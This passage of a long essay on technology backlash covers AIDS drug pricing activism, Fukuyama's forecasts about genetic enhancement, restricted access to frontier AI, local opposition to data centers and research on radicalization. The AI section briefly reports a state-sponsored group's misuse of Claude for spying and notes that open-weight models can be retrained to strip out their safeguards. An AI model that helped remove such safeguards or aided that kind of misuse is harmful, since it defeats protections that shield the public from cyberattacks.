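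The victory did not itself get the drugs to patients. The government said it had no plans to buy generics, according to CorpWatch's *South Africa*, and President Thabo Mbeki publicly doubted that HIV caused AIDS. The Treatment Action Campaign therefore sued the government. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the state to make nevirapine, a drug that helps stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies, available in public hospitals.

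Meanwhile, prices were falling fast. India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves, only on ways of making them, so Indian companies could legally copy the drugs. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the three-drug combination to MSF for $350 a year and to governments for $600. Senegal was then paying between $1,008 and $1,821 under a discount scheme that five patent-holding companies had agreed with the UN. By April 2003 the patent holders had cut their lowest price to $727, but generics cost about $201, according to MSF's *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions* (2003). Later prices appear in Dawn's *Cost of Aids drug slashed in India*, price surveys by MSF (2013) and MSF (2024), and The Global Fund's *Global Fund Agreements Substantially Reduce the Price of First-line HIV Treatment* (2023).

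| Date | Price of first-line treatment per adult per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, patented drugs | over $10,000 | MSF |
| February 2001, Cipla's offer to MSF | $350 | MSF |
| April 2003, generics | about $201 | MSF |
| Late 2003 or 2004, Cipla's three-in-one pill | $140 | Dawn |
| 2013 | just under $100 | MSF |
| August 2023 | under $45 | The Global Fund |
| June 2024 | $37 | MSF |

The last price is about ten cents a day, more than 99 percent below the first, for a better treatment. Competition caused most of the drop, and bulk purchases by donors helped. Activists made it politically damaging for companies and rich governments to block lower prices.

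A low price doesn't get a drug to people if nobody pays for the clinics. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, has a list price of more than $28,000 a year. A study described in EATG's *IDWeek 2025* (2025) estimated that companies could make it for $25 if five million people used it. Generic makers have promised it for $40 in 120 low- and middle-income countries from 2027, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *2025 CHAI HIV Market Report* (2025). But foreign aid cuts have weakened the services that would deliver it. In ten countries, 37 percent fewer people started preventive pills in the second quarter of 2025 than in an average quarter of 2024. By June 2026, lenacapavir had reached only 20,000 people in low-income countries, against an estimated need of 20 million, according to HIV i-Base's *CHAI reports impact of cuts in HIV, CD4 and viral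 load testing*.

### Why the movement stayed peaceful

AIDS activists had about as strong a grievance as anyone can have, because a company owned a drug that might keep them alive and they couldn't afford it. If unequal access to a technology were enough to cause violence, it should have led these activists to violence.

One likely reason AIDS activists didn't turn to violence is that patients depended on the people they were angry with. A cropper in 1812 gained if the shearing frames disappeared, but an AIDS patient who burned down a laboratory would have destroyed his own next treatment. Activists also asked for things that particular officials and executives could grant, such as a lower price or a place in a trial, and won some of these within months. These successes gave them a reason to keep using methods that worked and didn't frighten off doctors, journalists and politicians.

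People who want more of something sometimes turn violent. The Lancashire crowds who rioted over food prices in 1812 wanted bread. But a crowd can seize flour, not the results of a clinical trial that nobody has run. Leadership and luck may also have mattered, though one movement can't show how much.

A demand for access is also easier to meet halfway than a demand to stop. In the broadcast *Surviving but Going Broke* (1989), the head of the San Francisco AIDS Foundation accepted that Burroughs Wellcome deserved a "fair profit" and disputed only how much was fair. In poor countries, a company could compromise at even less cost. Suppose it sells a drug at $10,000 a year to 100,000 patients in rich countries and 1,000 in poor ones. If it lets a generic maker supply the poor countries at $350, it loses at most $10 million of its $1.01 billion in sales, about 1 percent, and perhaps a million people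 get treatment. The company is more worried that cheap pills will be resold in rich countries, or that patients there will ask why they pay so much more. A separate arrangement in another country can't satisfy someone who wants a data center gone.

### Forecasts about enhancement and longer life

Some writers have predicted a much more violent reaction if rich people buy biological advantages for their children. The best-known forecast is in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. He argues that rich and successful parents can't currently be sure of having talented children, because chance determines which genes a child inherits. If parents could choose their children's genes, elites would pass on biological as well as social advantages. Those children might come to see their success as deserved and themselves as a different kind of person, which would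 undermine the belief that all humans have equal rights.

Fukuyama doubts that voters would accept this. He calls it one of the few future issues that could lead to people "picking up guns and bombs and using them on other people". He sees two possible responses, a ban on enhancement or a state program to give poor children the same improvements. He prefers the ban but admits it might fail, and says nobody can know whether genetic inequality or genetic equality is more likely. In a talk that May, he cited South Korea as an example of regulation that had worked. In the early 1990s, 122 boys were born there for every 100 girls because parents were choosing sons, and the ratio moved back toward normal after the government began to enforce its existing laws.

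*Normal Human Variation*, a philosophical article, replies that Fukuyama overlooks the inequality people are born with. Biological differences contribute to inequality, so equality might require enhancing those at the bottom. This is close to Fukuyama's second way out, but the article treats it as a reason to welcome the technology rather than a way to repair the damage. Whether the technology reduces inequality then depends on who gets it. *Heritable polygenic editing*, a modeling study of editing many genes in embryos at once, suggests that if only the better-off used it, conditions such as heart disease and depression could become concentrated among everyone else.

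The response to AIDS does not fit Fukuyama's forecast well. In the late 1990s, whether people with HIV lived depended on whether they could afford treatment, and the response was petitions and lawsuits. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1 percent of American men lived nearly 15 years longer than the poorest 1 percent, and that gap has not caused an uprising either. But enhancement might provoke more anger than medicine does, because an enhanced child may take a university place that another child would have won, while treating a child for HIV takes nothing from other children. Parents might therefore want enhancement banned more than they want it made cheaper.

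Many people expect such technologies to favor the rich. In a 2013 Pew survey about treatments that would let people live to 120, about two-thirds of Americans thought only the wealthy would have access, and about eight in ten thought everyone should be able to get them. In 2016, 73 percent told Pew that brain implants would increase inequality because only the wealthy would have them at first. Polls have also found that most people oppose engineering embryos for traits such as intelligence and height, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. These answers support the part of Fukuyama's argument about unequal access, but they don't show that anyone would fight over it.

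Nobody has yet been able to test the forecast of violence. Walker, in *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, counts only three gene-edited babies since the book came out, all born in China in 2018 and 2019. Fukuyama's worry about longer life is stagnation rather than violence, and it would apply even if everyone got the treatment. In a later interview, *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he called routine life extension a social "disaster" because societies change when one generation replaces another.

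### Who gets the best AI

Access to AI is far less unequal than access to AIDS drugs was in 2000. ChatGPT has had a free version since it opened in November 2022, and subscribers pay for higher limits and stronger models. In December 2024 OpenAI added a plan that costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, which is more than the average annual income in the poorest countries. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's permission, so open-weight models widen access to AI roughly as generic drugs widened access to HIV treatment.

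Access is narrowest for the newest and most capable models, which developers may keep to themselves or share with a few partners. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that in June 2026 the G7 group of rich democracies had discussed "trusted partner" access to American models while China offered free AI to developing countries.

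A developer might hold a model back because a few users could do great harm with it. Suppose 100 million people want a model that is good at breaking into computers, and one in a million would use it for a serious attack. Releasing it openly would give it to 100 attackers. Limiting it to 1,000 carefully checked users would probably keep it from all of them, but would also deny it to about a million harmless people for every attacker kept out.

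Developers can compromise by offering a model through their own computers and watching for abuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Controlled access didn't prevent the misuse, but it let the company detect it and ban the accounts involved. A developer can't do that with an open-weight model, because it can't recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards.

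When officials withheld drugs to protect AIDS patients, the patients could reasonably answer that they were willing to take the risk. This argument is weaker for AI because most of the people at risk from a cyberattack aren't the ones asking for the model. But outsiders often can't tell whether safety is the real reason for restricting access. Suppose a developer lets 50 large companies use a new model to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals get something similar. That may protect millions of their customers, but a small hospital that isn't included still has to wait, and it will notice if the 50 companies are also the developer's biggest clients. If officials choose who gets access, the hospital may suspect political favoritism instead.

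In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model, citing the risk of misuse. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity, and others complained that they couldn't check its claims. OpenAI released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave people time to study smaller versions, but the lack of evidence of misuse also made the original warning look exaggerated.

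There is little evidence that restricted access has made the wider public resentful. Users protested in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an older model many of them liked, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. But they were angry about losing a familiar product, which no elite had kept for itself. China's offer suggests that its government sees an advantage in appealing to countries that fear exclusion, but a diplomatic pitch is weak evidence of how people in those countries feel. The gunman in Indianapolis left a note opposing data centers, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home had allegedly written about human extinction, but neither asked for better access to AI.

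By Runciman's reasoning, people may not feel deprived of an unreleased AI model because few of them know what it can do. Free versions also improve, so someone without the best model may expect something as good before long, like Hirschman's driver, who sees the next lane move and expects his own to follow. And many critics of AI, such as illustrators who have lost clients to it, don't want more of it, which is why some proposals would share its income instead. Resentment over access seems more likely to start among businesses than among the public, because a small software firm that loses a contract to a rival with early access knows that the rival has a model it can't get.

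## Data centers, local burdens and what compensation can buy

Many people who live near a proposed data center oppose it, including some who use AI every day. Their grievance differs from that of a software firm that wants the newest AI model but can't get it. The residents have fought mostly in council meetings, courts and elections, and they often win.

### What a data center takes and gives

A 100-megawatt data center, which is modest for the largest operators, can use as much electricity as 90,000 homes, according to *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026). Together, American data centers use about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity (Fortune, 2026).

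A utility that builds new lines and substations for a data center normally recovers the cost from everyone it serves, so other customers can end up paying for some of it. If the upgrades cost $500 million and the utility spreads this over 20 years and 500,000 households, each household pays $50 a year, leaving out interest. A data center that buys a lot of power for decades helps pay for the rest of the grid, which can lower other people's bills. But if the developer cancels the project after the utility has built the lines, the households still owe the money. New demand can also raise the price of power until someone builds more power plants.

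Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in a Fortune (2026) report on stalled projects, said the cost of such improvements goes to "the people, the consumers of the utility". The complaint is often fair, but a household can't tell from its bill how much a data center added. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* lists other causes of rising prices, including an outdated grid, hurricanes and wildfires.

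Data centers also use water for cooling, about 17 billion gallons in 2023 according to Fortune. That is roughly a seventh of a gallon a day for each American, but the national total is a poor guide to the burden, which depends on where the water comes from. Clark and Halsey cite a Microsoft data center in Iowa that used 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, about as much as seven golf courses use in a month. Such use might go unnoticed in a town on a large river, but not in a desert town with a falling water table. Amazon withdrew from a project in Tucson, Arizona, because of local concerns about water. Cooling systems that recirculate their water need much less of it, though they often use more electricity.

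Data centers also affect the people who live near them. Large sites can cover hundreds of acres. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a draft law in Memphis mentions backup generators, noise, vibration, lighting, traffic and air quality.

In return, a town gets tax revenue and some jobs. Construction can employ hundreds of people or more for a few years, but a finished data center needs far fewer. The tax revenue can be large. NVTC, a technology industry group, puts property taxes from data centers in northern Virginia at about $1.3 billion a year. *Most Americans Say “Not in My Backyard” to AI Data Centers* (2026), by the real estate brokerage Redfin, says these taxes have probably helped pay for a surge in school spending there, while homeowners' tax rates have gone down.

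States often give some of the money back through tax breaks. Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax, which cost it $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. *Virginia's $1.6B Data Center Tax Battle Reshapes Data Center Alley* (Crosley, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that officials expected the exemption to cost $1.54 million a year when lawmakers created it in 2008. Virginia's actual loss depends on how many of the data centers would have come without the exemption, which nobody knows. The counties that host data centers keep the property tax, while taxpayers all over the state share the cost of the exemption. Someone in a part of Virginia without data centers may therefore be subsidizing lower taxes in one of the richest parts of the country.

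### The growth of opposition

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to data centers and sells reports about it. An early count, cited by S&P Global, found at least 188 opposition groups. The number rose to 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026, then only to 843 in the second quarter. Some of the increase may reflect better tracking.

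According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter they blocked or delayed 45, worth $68 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) points out that those 45 amount to more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months.

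Counts of local moratoriums differ. GatherGov (2026), a company that tracks public meetings, found that 270 cities and counties adopted one between January and early September. In October, Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a much higher total that included outright bans. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new construction. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* reported that some governments now adopt moratoriums before anyone has proposed a project, which gives officials time to write rules. Boise, Idaho, adopted one in November although it had no applications for the "mega data centers" it was pausing.

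Voters have been just as firm. By the day after the November 2026 midterms, they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers, 46 of them in favor of tighter controls, Greenwood reports. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so voters in a typical town might favor controls less strongly. But support has also fallen across Virginia, which has more large data centers than any other state. The share of its voters who said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community has dropped from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent, according to The Spokesman-Review.

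Local moratoriums have slowed data center construction less than one might expect. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, checked each project in places with moratoriums, and Tom's Hardware reported the results in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Of about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in those places, only 2.3 are likely to be delayed, and companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online across the country in 2027. Many of the moratoriums don't cover the planned site or came after the developer had its permit. The estimate leaves out a pause in Texas. It also counts only delays caused by moratoriums, while Data Center Watch includes projects stopped by a lawsuit or a hostile council, so both sets of figures can be right.

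Tilton (2026) reports in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that bans are also concentrated in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new data centers are going to rural ones. Rural land is cheaper, so developers would probably have built there even without the bans. Still, a ban in a well-organized suburb may send the next data center to a county with one part-time planner. In *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*, Grossmann (2026) calls the tendency of powerful people to push harms onto those who can't object a traditional political constraint.

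Opponents of data centers can usually challenge them through courts and votes. That may help explain why violence such as the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis has been rare compared with the number of disputes.

### An industrial neighbor or a verdict on AI?

Researchers disagree about what people object to in data centers. Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues at Harvard and MIT designed a survey in which 1,000 Americans said whether they would support a data center, a car factory, a petrochemical plant or an e-commerce warehouse in their area. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centers 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data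 centers as they judge other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens.

Respondents also said how they expected a large facility to affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher ones. About half of that gap disappeared once Ansolabehere controlled for the other beliefs. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, though Axios, describing the same survey, reported that it mattered twice as much as electricity prices.

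That result is weaker than it looks, because saying that a data center would make your town a worse place to live is nearly the same as saying that you oppose it. The two answers would be correlated whether people were worried about noise, disliked technology companies or had heard a neighbor complain.

Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) ran a randomized survey experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. Data centers drew more opposition than even nuclear plants, and that opposition went along with distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government, according to *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026). People seemed to weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but to judge the whole AI industry when they considered a data center. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, said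 "people are channeling that resistance into data centers", according to *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026).

Researchers can use random assignment to show that people like data centers less than nuclear plants, but not to show that distrust of technology companies is the reason, because they can't assign people to distrust those companies. Both studies found data centers less popular than warehouses, the only comparison they share.

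Ansolabehere's survey dates from November 2025, and the UVA studies began in June 2026. Opinion changed a great deal in between, but these polls suggest that question wording also matters.

| Date | Source | What people judged | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Axios, on the Harvard-MIT survey | A data center in their area, alongside other facilities | 32% | 40% |
| December 2025 | Clark and Halsey | A "hyperscale" data center for training AI, after figures on its water and power use | over 60% | under 15% |
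| February–March 2026 | Annenberg | New data centers in their area | 49% | 21% |
| June 2026 | UVA | A local data center "to support artificial intelligence" | 65% | under 20% |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | New data centers in their area | 61% | 14% |

YouGov carried out both 2025 surveys about a month apart, yet opposition was nearly twice as high in the second. Respondents were probably reacting to hearing that the data center would be huge, need a lot of water and be used to train AI, since few people can have changed their minds that quickly.

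The two Annenberg surveys are the best evidence of a real change, because they used the same question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. Over the same period, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference within the margin of error. By summer, Annenberg's plain question about data centers produced nearly as much opposition as UVA's question about AI, perhaps because people had come to associate data centers with AI without being reminded.

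Opposition to local data centers does not seem to depend only on people's views of AI. Frequent users are much more hopeful about AI than people who never use it, and 29 percent of them expect it to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of nonusers. But 60 percent of frequent users oppose a local data center, almost as many as the 64 percent of nonusers who do. Clark and Halsey had found users noticeably more supportive of data centers in December, so the difference may have faded as the issue became better known.

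Distrust of companies fits these results better than dislike of the technology. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still doubt that its maker will protect the town's wells. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (Heering and Voeten, 2025), which reports an experiment in Germany, supports this. People strongly preferred data centers run by German or European firms to those run by American or Chinese ones, and the effect of ownership was large even compared with that of large increases in electricity prices. But the German respondents may have been worried about espionage or dependence on foreign powers, which an Ohio farmer has less reason to fear from an American company.

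Only 8 percent of data center opponents knew of one near their home, according to a poll by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI labs, reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Few Americans of any opinion live near a data center, and people can object to a noisy building before it arrives, so this doesn't prove that the opposition isn't really local, though it is sometimes taken that way. The same poll found 38 percent in favor of a data center near their home and 34 percent against, a much more favorable result than Annenberg's from about the same time. Milltown's clients have an interest in such results, but the Harvard-MIT survey, which had no such connection, had found similar numbers.

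When Gallup asked data center opponents for their reasons in March 2026, 22 percent cited quality of life and 14 percent cited a negative view of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). In UVA's June survey, opponents used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" most. So people care about what a data center would do to their town. Distrust probably affects how much harm they expect and whether they believe a company that offers to compensate for it.

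### The price of support

UVA's June survey, published in the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), included about 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 either opposed a local data center or had no opinion. The survey asked them to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a deal with their local government to give every resident a one-time tax rebate, and asked how large the rebate would have to be for them to say they supported the project.

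The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent of respondents wanted more than $1 million or would not accept any amount. The institute, which regards data centers as vital to national security, calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

Developers of the largest projects could afford that. Festus, Missouri, the town near St. Louis that voted out its council incumbents, has about 12,000 people, so a rebate of $10,000 each would cost $120 million. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) puts the value of the data center there at $6 billion, which makes the rebate 2 percent of the project's value. If the people of Festus resembled those in the survey, the rebate would win over half of the 82 percent who weren't already supporters, raising total support to about 59 percent. A developer couldn't buy near-unanimous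 agreement at any realistic price, because about 18 percent of all residents would demand more than $1 million or refuse any amount.

These answers are to a hypothetical question, and a person who expects to bargain has reason to start high. Others may have named a round number without thinking about what they would have to live with. Over 20 years, $10,000 comes to $500 a year, which might seem generous if the data center is far away but too little if it hums constantly outside the bedroom window.

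The price also rose with income, from a median of $10,000 for households earning less than $75,000 a year to $50,000 for those earning more than $150,000. A developer looking for the cheapest agreement would therefore go to a poor town. If every developer did this, poor towns would end up with most of the noise and pollution. Economists might defend such agreements because $10,000 does more for a poor family than for a rich one, and the family is free to refuse, but residents could fairly say that they had agreed only because they needed the money.

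### Why payment can look like a bribe

Offering compensation can also reduce the support a project already has. In 1993 the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of central Switzerland, where the village of Wolfenschiessen was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). At first, 50.8 percent said they would accept the repository in their community. The economists then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident, with offers ranging from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year. Acceptance fell to 24.6 percent.

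On the usual economic view this makes no sense, since a repository plus $6,500 a year is better than a repository alone. When the researchers offered more money to people who had refused, all but one refused again.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed the drop to what they called the crowding out of civic duty. Switzerland had to put its nuclear waste somewhere, and some residents felt they ought to accept it if their village was the safest place. Once they were offered money, residents considered what the deal was worth to them instead of what they owed the country, and many decided it wasn't worth enough. The researchers also asked whether the offer had made the repository seem more dangerous, since people rarely pay others to accept something harmless, and found that few respondents had taken it that way.

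Many of those who refused said they couldn't be bribed. A bribe gives someone a private reason to decide a public question. A villager voting on nuclear waste is supposed to consider whether the site is safe, including for people who can't vote, such as children. A payment to everyone who lives there doesn't affect safety, so accepting it can feel like selling one's judgment. Compensation for a particular harm seems different. Hardly anyone would call it a bribe if a company drilled a new well for a farmer whose old one had run dry, because the company would be repairing damage.

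The Swiss survey was hypothetical, like UVA's, and asking people the same question twice may have made them suspicious. Voters in Wolfenschiessen later backed the repository after compensation had been offered, although the canton rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. So an offer of money doesn't always destroy support, particularly after years of negotiation.

Americans also have less reason to accept a data center out of civic duty. A Swiss villager could accept the repository for the good of the country, but a data center belongs to a company that profits from it. Supporters do appeal to patriotism by warning that China will win the AI race. But in a May 2026 poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, only 10 percent of voters ranked beating China first among seven priorities for data centers, and 36 percent ranked it last (*Data Centers*, 2026). If few people feel obliged to accept a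 data center, money can't crowd out much of that feeling. It could still look like a bribe, especially if the company offers it just before a vote and pays only if the vote goes its way.

UVA's price question couldn't detect whether the rebate would offend existing supporters, because the researchers asked it only of people who weren't supporters. The estimate of 59 percent support in Festus assumes that no existing supporter would be offended. A later UVA experiment on local investment is better suited to detecting lost support. UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) explains that the researchers randomly divided people into four groups to test which types of investment they would prefer, and measured opinions before and after.

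Spending on shared services may seem less like a bribe than a check to each voter would. Henrico County, Virginia, puts new tax revenue from data centers into a fund that lowers the price of homes for local workers. Mecklenburg County, Virginia, has a "data center dividend" that included $1.5 million in tax cuts in a recent budget, or about $50 for each of the county's roughly 30,000 residents. At that rate, it would take 200 years to reach UVA's median price, though residents also benefit from the county's other uses of the revenue.

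In a June 2026 poll, 59 percent of people said higher energy or water prices would be on their minds if someone proposed a data center nearby, while only 27 percent mentioned jobs and 27 percent tax revenue, according to Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026). A town that has recently lost its main employer may see things differently. MultiState describes a Maine town of fewer than 5,000 people whose paper mill closed in 2023, taking hundreds of jobs and more than $1 million in tax revenue with it. Local officials voted unanimously to approve a data center on the old mill site, and nobody spoke for or against it. The neighbors also had less to lose because the site was already industrial.

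### Promises to cover the cost of power

On March 4, 2026, several large data center developers signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House's urging. They promised to pay the full cost of the new power generation they need, so that other customers wouldn't have to. The pledge is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it is not a credible commitment by itself. A company that later found it cheaper to draw on the existing supply could do so and risk only bad publicity.

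Voters seem to distinguish between a voluntary pledge and a legal requirement. In the Rainey Center's poll, 56 percent supported the pledge after reading a description saying it required companies to build their own power plants. After being told in a later question that it was voluntary, only 15 percent thought that was enough, and 61 percent wanted Congress to make it binding.

There is little sign that the pledge has reduced opposition. Opposition rose 12 points between Annenberg's first survey, conducted around the time of the signing, and its second. This doesn't prove that the pledge failed, because only 9 percent of voters in the Rainey poll had heard about the signing, too few for it to have changed many minds.

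The Rainey Center argues that better information would help. After it told voters that modern data centers recycle their water, 37 percent said they had become more supportive and 6 percent less so. It reports similar shifts for the pledge and for community benefits. But the poll had no comparison group, and people who have just read a favorable claim tend to answer in line with it. Someone who still opposes data centers, but slightly less strongly, also counts as "more supportive".

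Clark and Halsey ran a stricter test. They gave everyone the water and electricity figures for the Iowa data center, then told a random third how much water golf courses use and another third how much electricity homes and aluminum smelters use. In every group, more than 60 percent opposed a local data center. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because putting water use in perspective is different from promising to recycle it. But the randomized result is more reliable, and it suggests that explaining the numbers won't be enough to overcome opposition.

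Even if companies kept their pledges to cover their own costs, the effect on public support might be limited. In the Harvard-MIT survey, the gap in support between people who expected lower electricity prices and people who expected higher ones shrank to about 18 points after accounting for other beliefs. A company that covers its own costs promises only that bills won't rise, so it could expect to gain less than 18 points. The pledge also wouldn't address noise or land use.

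Some states now use rules instead of relying on promises. In 2025 Oregon became one of the first to make utilities charge data centers different rates from other industries, because data centers cause extra costs. A utility can also require a data center to make minimum payments for years, so that households don't have to cover the costs if it closes early. Local governments can negotiate a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer commits, before construction begins, to local hiring, payments or grid upgrades. If the contract is well drafted, the town can sue when the company breaks it. Two-thirds of voters in the Rainey poll wanted to require such an agreement.

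Many people say they want binding terms for data centers rather than a ban, though whether such terms would calm opponents is still mostly a guess. In July 2026, ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, commissioned a survey of 2,202 registered voters. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that 42 percent saw benefits in data centers but wanted stronger rules for them, 29 percent wanted communities to limit construction, and 14 percent wanted communities to support it. ARI combines the first two groups to report that 71 percent want "stronger rules or limits", but a developer could combine the first and third to report that 56 percent see benefits. A binding agreement has the best chance of persuading the 42 percent who fall in both totals. Zhang and Siddiki's *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* reports that in northern Virginia, where people have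 lived beside data centers for years, residents resist new ones but also have specific wishes about how to regulate them.

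## Attacks on researchers and executives before the AI boom

From the late 1970s on, small groups and lone attackers in several countries targeted computer scientists, geneticists, animal researchers and company executives because of their work. Many law-abiding people shared the attackers' fears about technology, just as many people in Indianapolis shared the gunman's dislike of data centers. Why only a handful of people with these fears turned violent is a separate question from why they were angry. Most research on why people turn violent concerns jihadists and other political extremists, so it applies to attacks over technology only by analogy.

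### Radical opinions and radical acts

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared the path to terrorism to a staircase that narrows as it rises. Relative deprivation belongs on the ground floor, where everyone who feels unfairly treated stands. Some climb to the first floor looking for a way to improve their situation. Those who find none may climb to the second, where they get angry at the people they blame, and then to the third, where they come to see terrorism as morally right. On the fourth floor they join a terrorist group, and on the fifth they stop seeing civilians on the other side as fully human.

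Being unable to get a grievance heard matters most on the first floor. Someone who expects a fair hearing from a court or a council has less reason to keep climbing toward violence. If the staircase model is accurate, governments can prevent some violence long before anyone plans it by giving people on the lower floors a lawful way to get results.

Lygre (2009), in *Terrorisme*, reviewed the research behind each floor of Moghaddam's staircase and found support for most of its psychological theories, but none for the steps from one floor to the next. Psychologists have shown that people who feel deprived get angry and that groups can make their members conform, but not that the anger leads people to join the groups. The staircase also doesn't fully fit Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, because one of its floors involves joining a terrorist group, which he never did.

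*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) replaced the staircase with two pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathizers and people who think the cause justifies violence, to the few who feel personally obliged to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through activists who obey the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels, move back down, or be near the top of one pyramid and the bottom of the other.

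The best reason to distinguish radical opinion from violent action is that far more people hold radical opinions than act on them. In polls, at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing in defense of Islam was sometimes or often justified, or about 50,000 adults in each country. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that perhaps hundreds acted. If 500 did, that is 1 percent, and they conclude that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. The figure is rough because nobody has an exact count of those who acted, and it is easy to give a pollster an extreme answer. But even if ten times as many had acted, 90 percent would not have. *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence* (Schuurman, 2020) likewise describes non-involvement in violence as the most common outcome of radicalization.

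Some people also turn to violence without holding radical ideas. They follow a friend or relative who is already involved, want status or excitement, or drift from small illegal acts to larger ones. Some adopt the ideology only after joining. Officials who look for future attackers by searching for angry opinions will therefore find many harmless people and miss some dangerous ones.

Lone attackers are harder to fit into this model because no group draws them in. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest two types. The "disconnected-disordered" type has a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems and some experience with weapons, much like many assassins and school attackers. They give Kaczynski as an example. The "caring-compelled" type has normal social ties but feels other people's suffering so strongly that doing nothing seems wrong. Their example is Clayton Waagner, an anti-abortion extremist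 who turned to threats against clinics after holding his stillborn granddaughter. They admit that people like Waagner are a problem for the model, because strong feeling does seem to have led him directly from opinion to action.

### Do closed channels lead to violence?

*Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 103 European and North American extremists who took part in terrorist violence with 103 who did not. Few studies include non-violent extremists.

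The violent extremists had less political representation than the others, as would be expected if closed political channels push people toward violence. About 31 percent of them had a party that gave at least some voice to their views, compared with 47 percent of the others. But Schuurman and Carthy made 118 such comparisons, and about six of those would look significant by chance alone at the usual statistical threshold. The difference in representation is not significant under the stricter threshold they used to allow for this.

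Schuurman and Carthy's result for peaceful activism is much stronger. Only 25 percent of the violent extremists had taken part in it while radicalizing, compared with 65 percent of the others. Campaigning may give people an alternative to violence, or people who dislike violence may be more likely to campaign. Surprisingly, the violent extremists were also less likely to have joined an extremist group (56 percent, against 83 percent). They suggest that many groups restrain their members because an attack would bring the police down on everyone. This doesn't apply to groups that regard violence as the only effective method, whose followers were much more likely to attack.

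The violent extremists were also more likely than the nonviolent ones to have access to weapons (81 percent against 38 percent). Some of them presumably got weapons because they had already decided to attack, so the gap exaggerates how much access matters, but an attack still requires means and opportunity as well as a motive.

The history of nuclear power offers some evidence that shutting opponents out of decisions about a technology can lead to escalation. In 1977 French police killed one person and wounded more than 100 at a protest against the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, and some opponents later turned to sabotage. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared anti-nuclear movements in several countries and found that governments avoided the worst escalation when they talked to opponents early and made concessions. But those governments may have faced calmer opponents to begin with.

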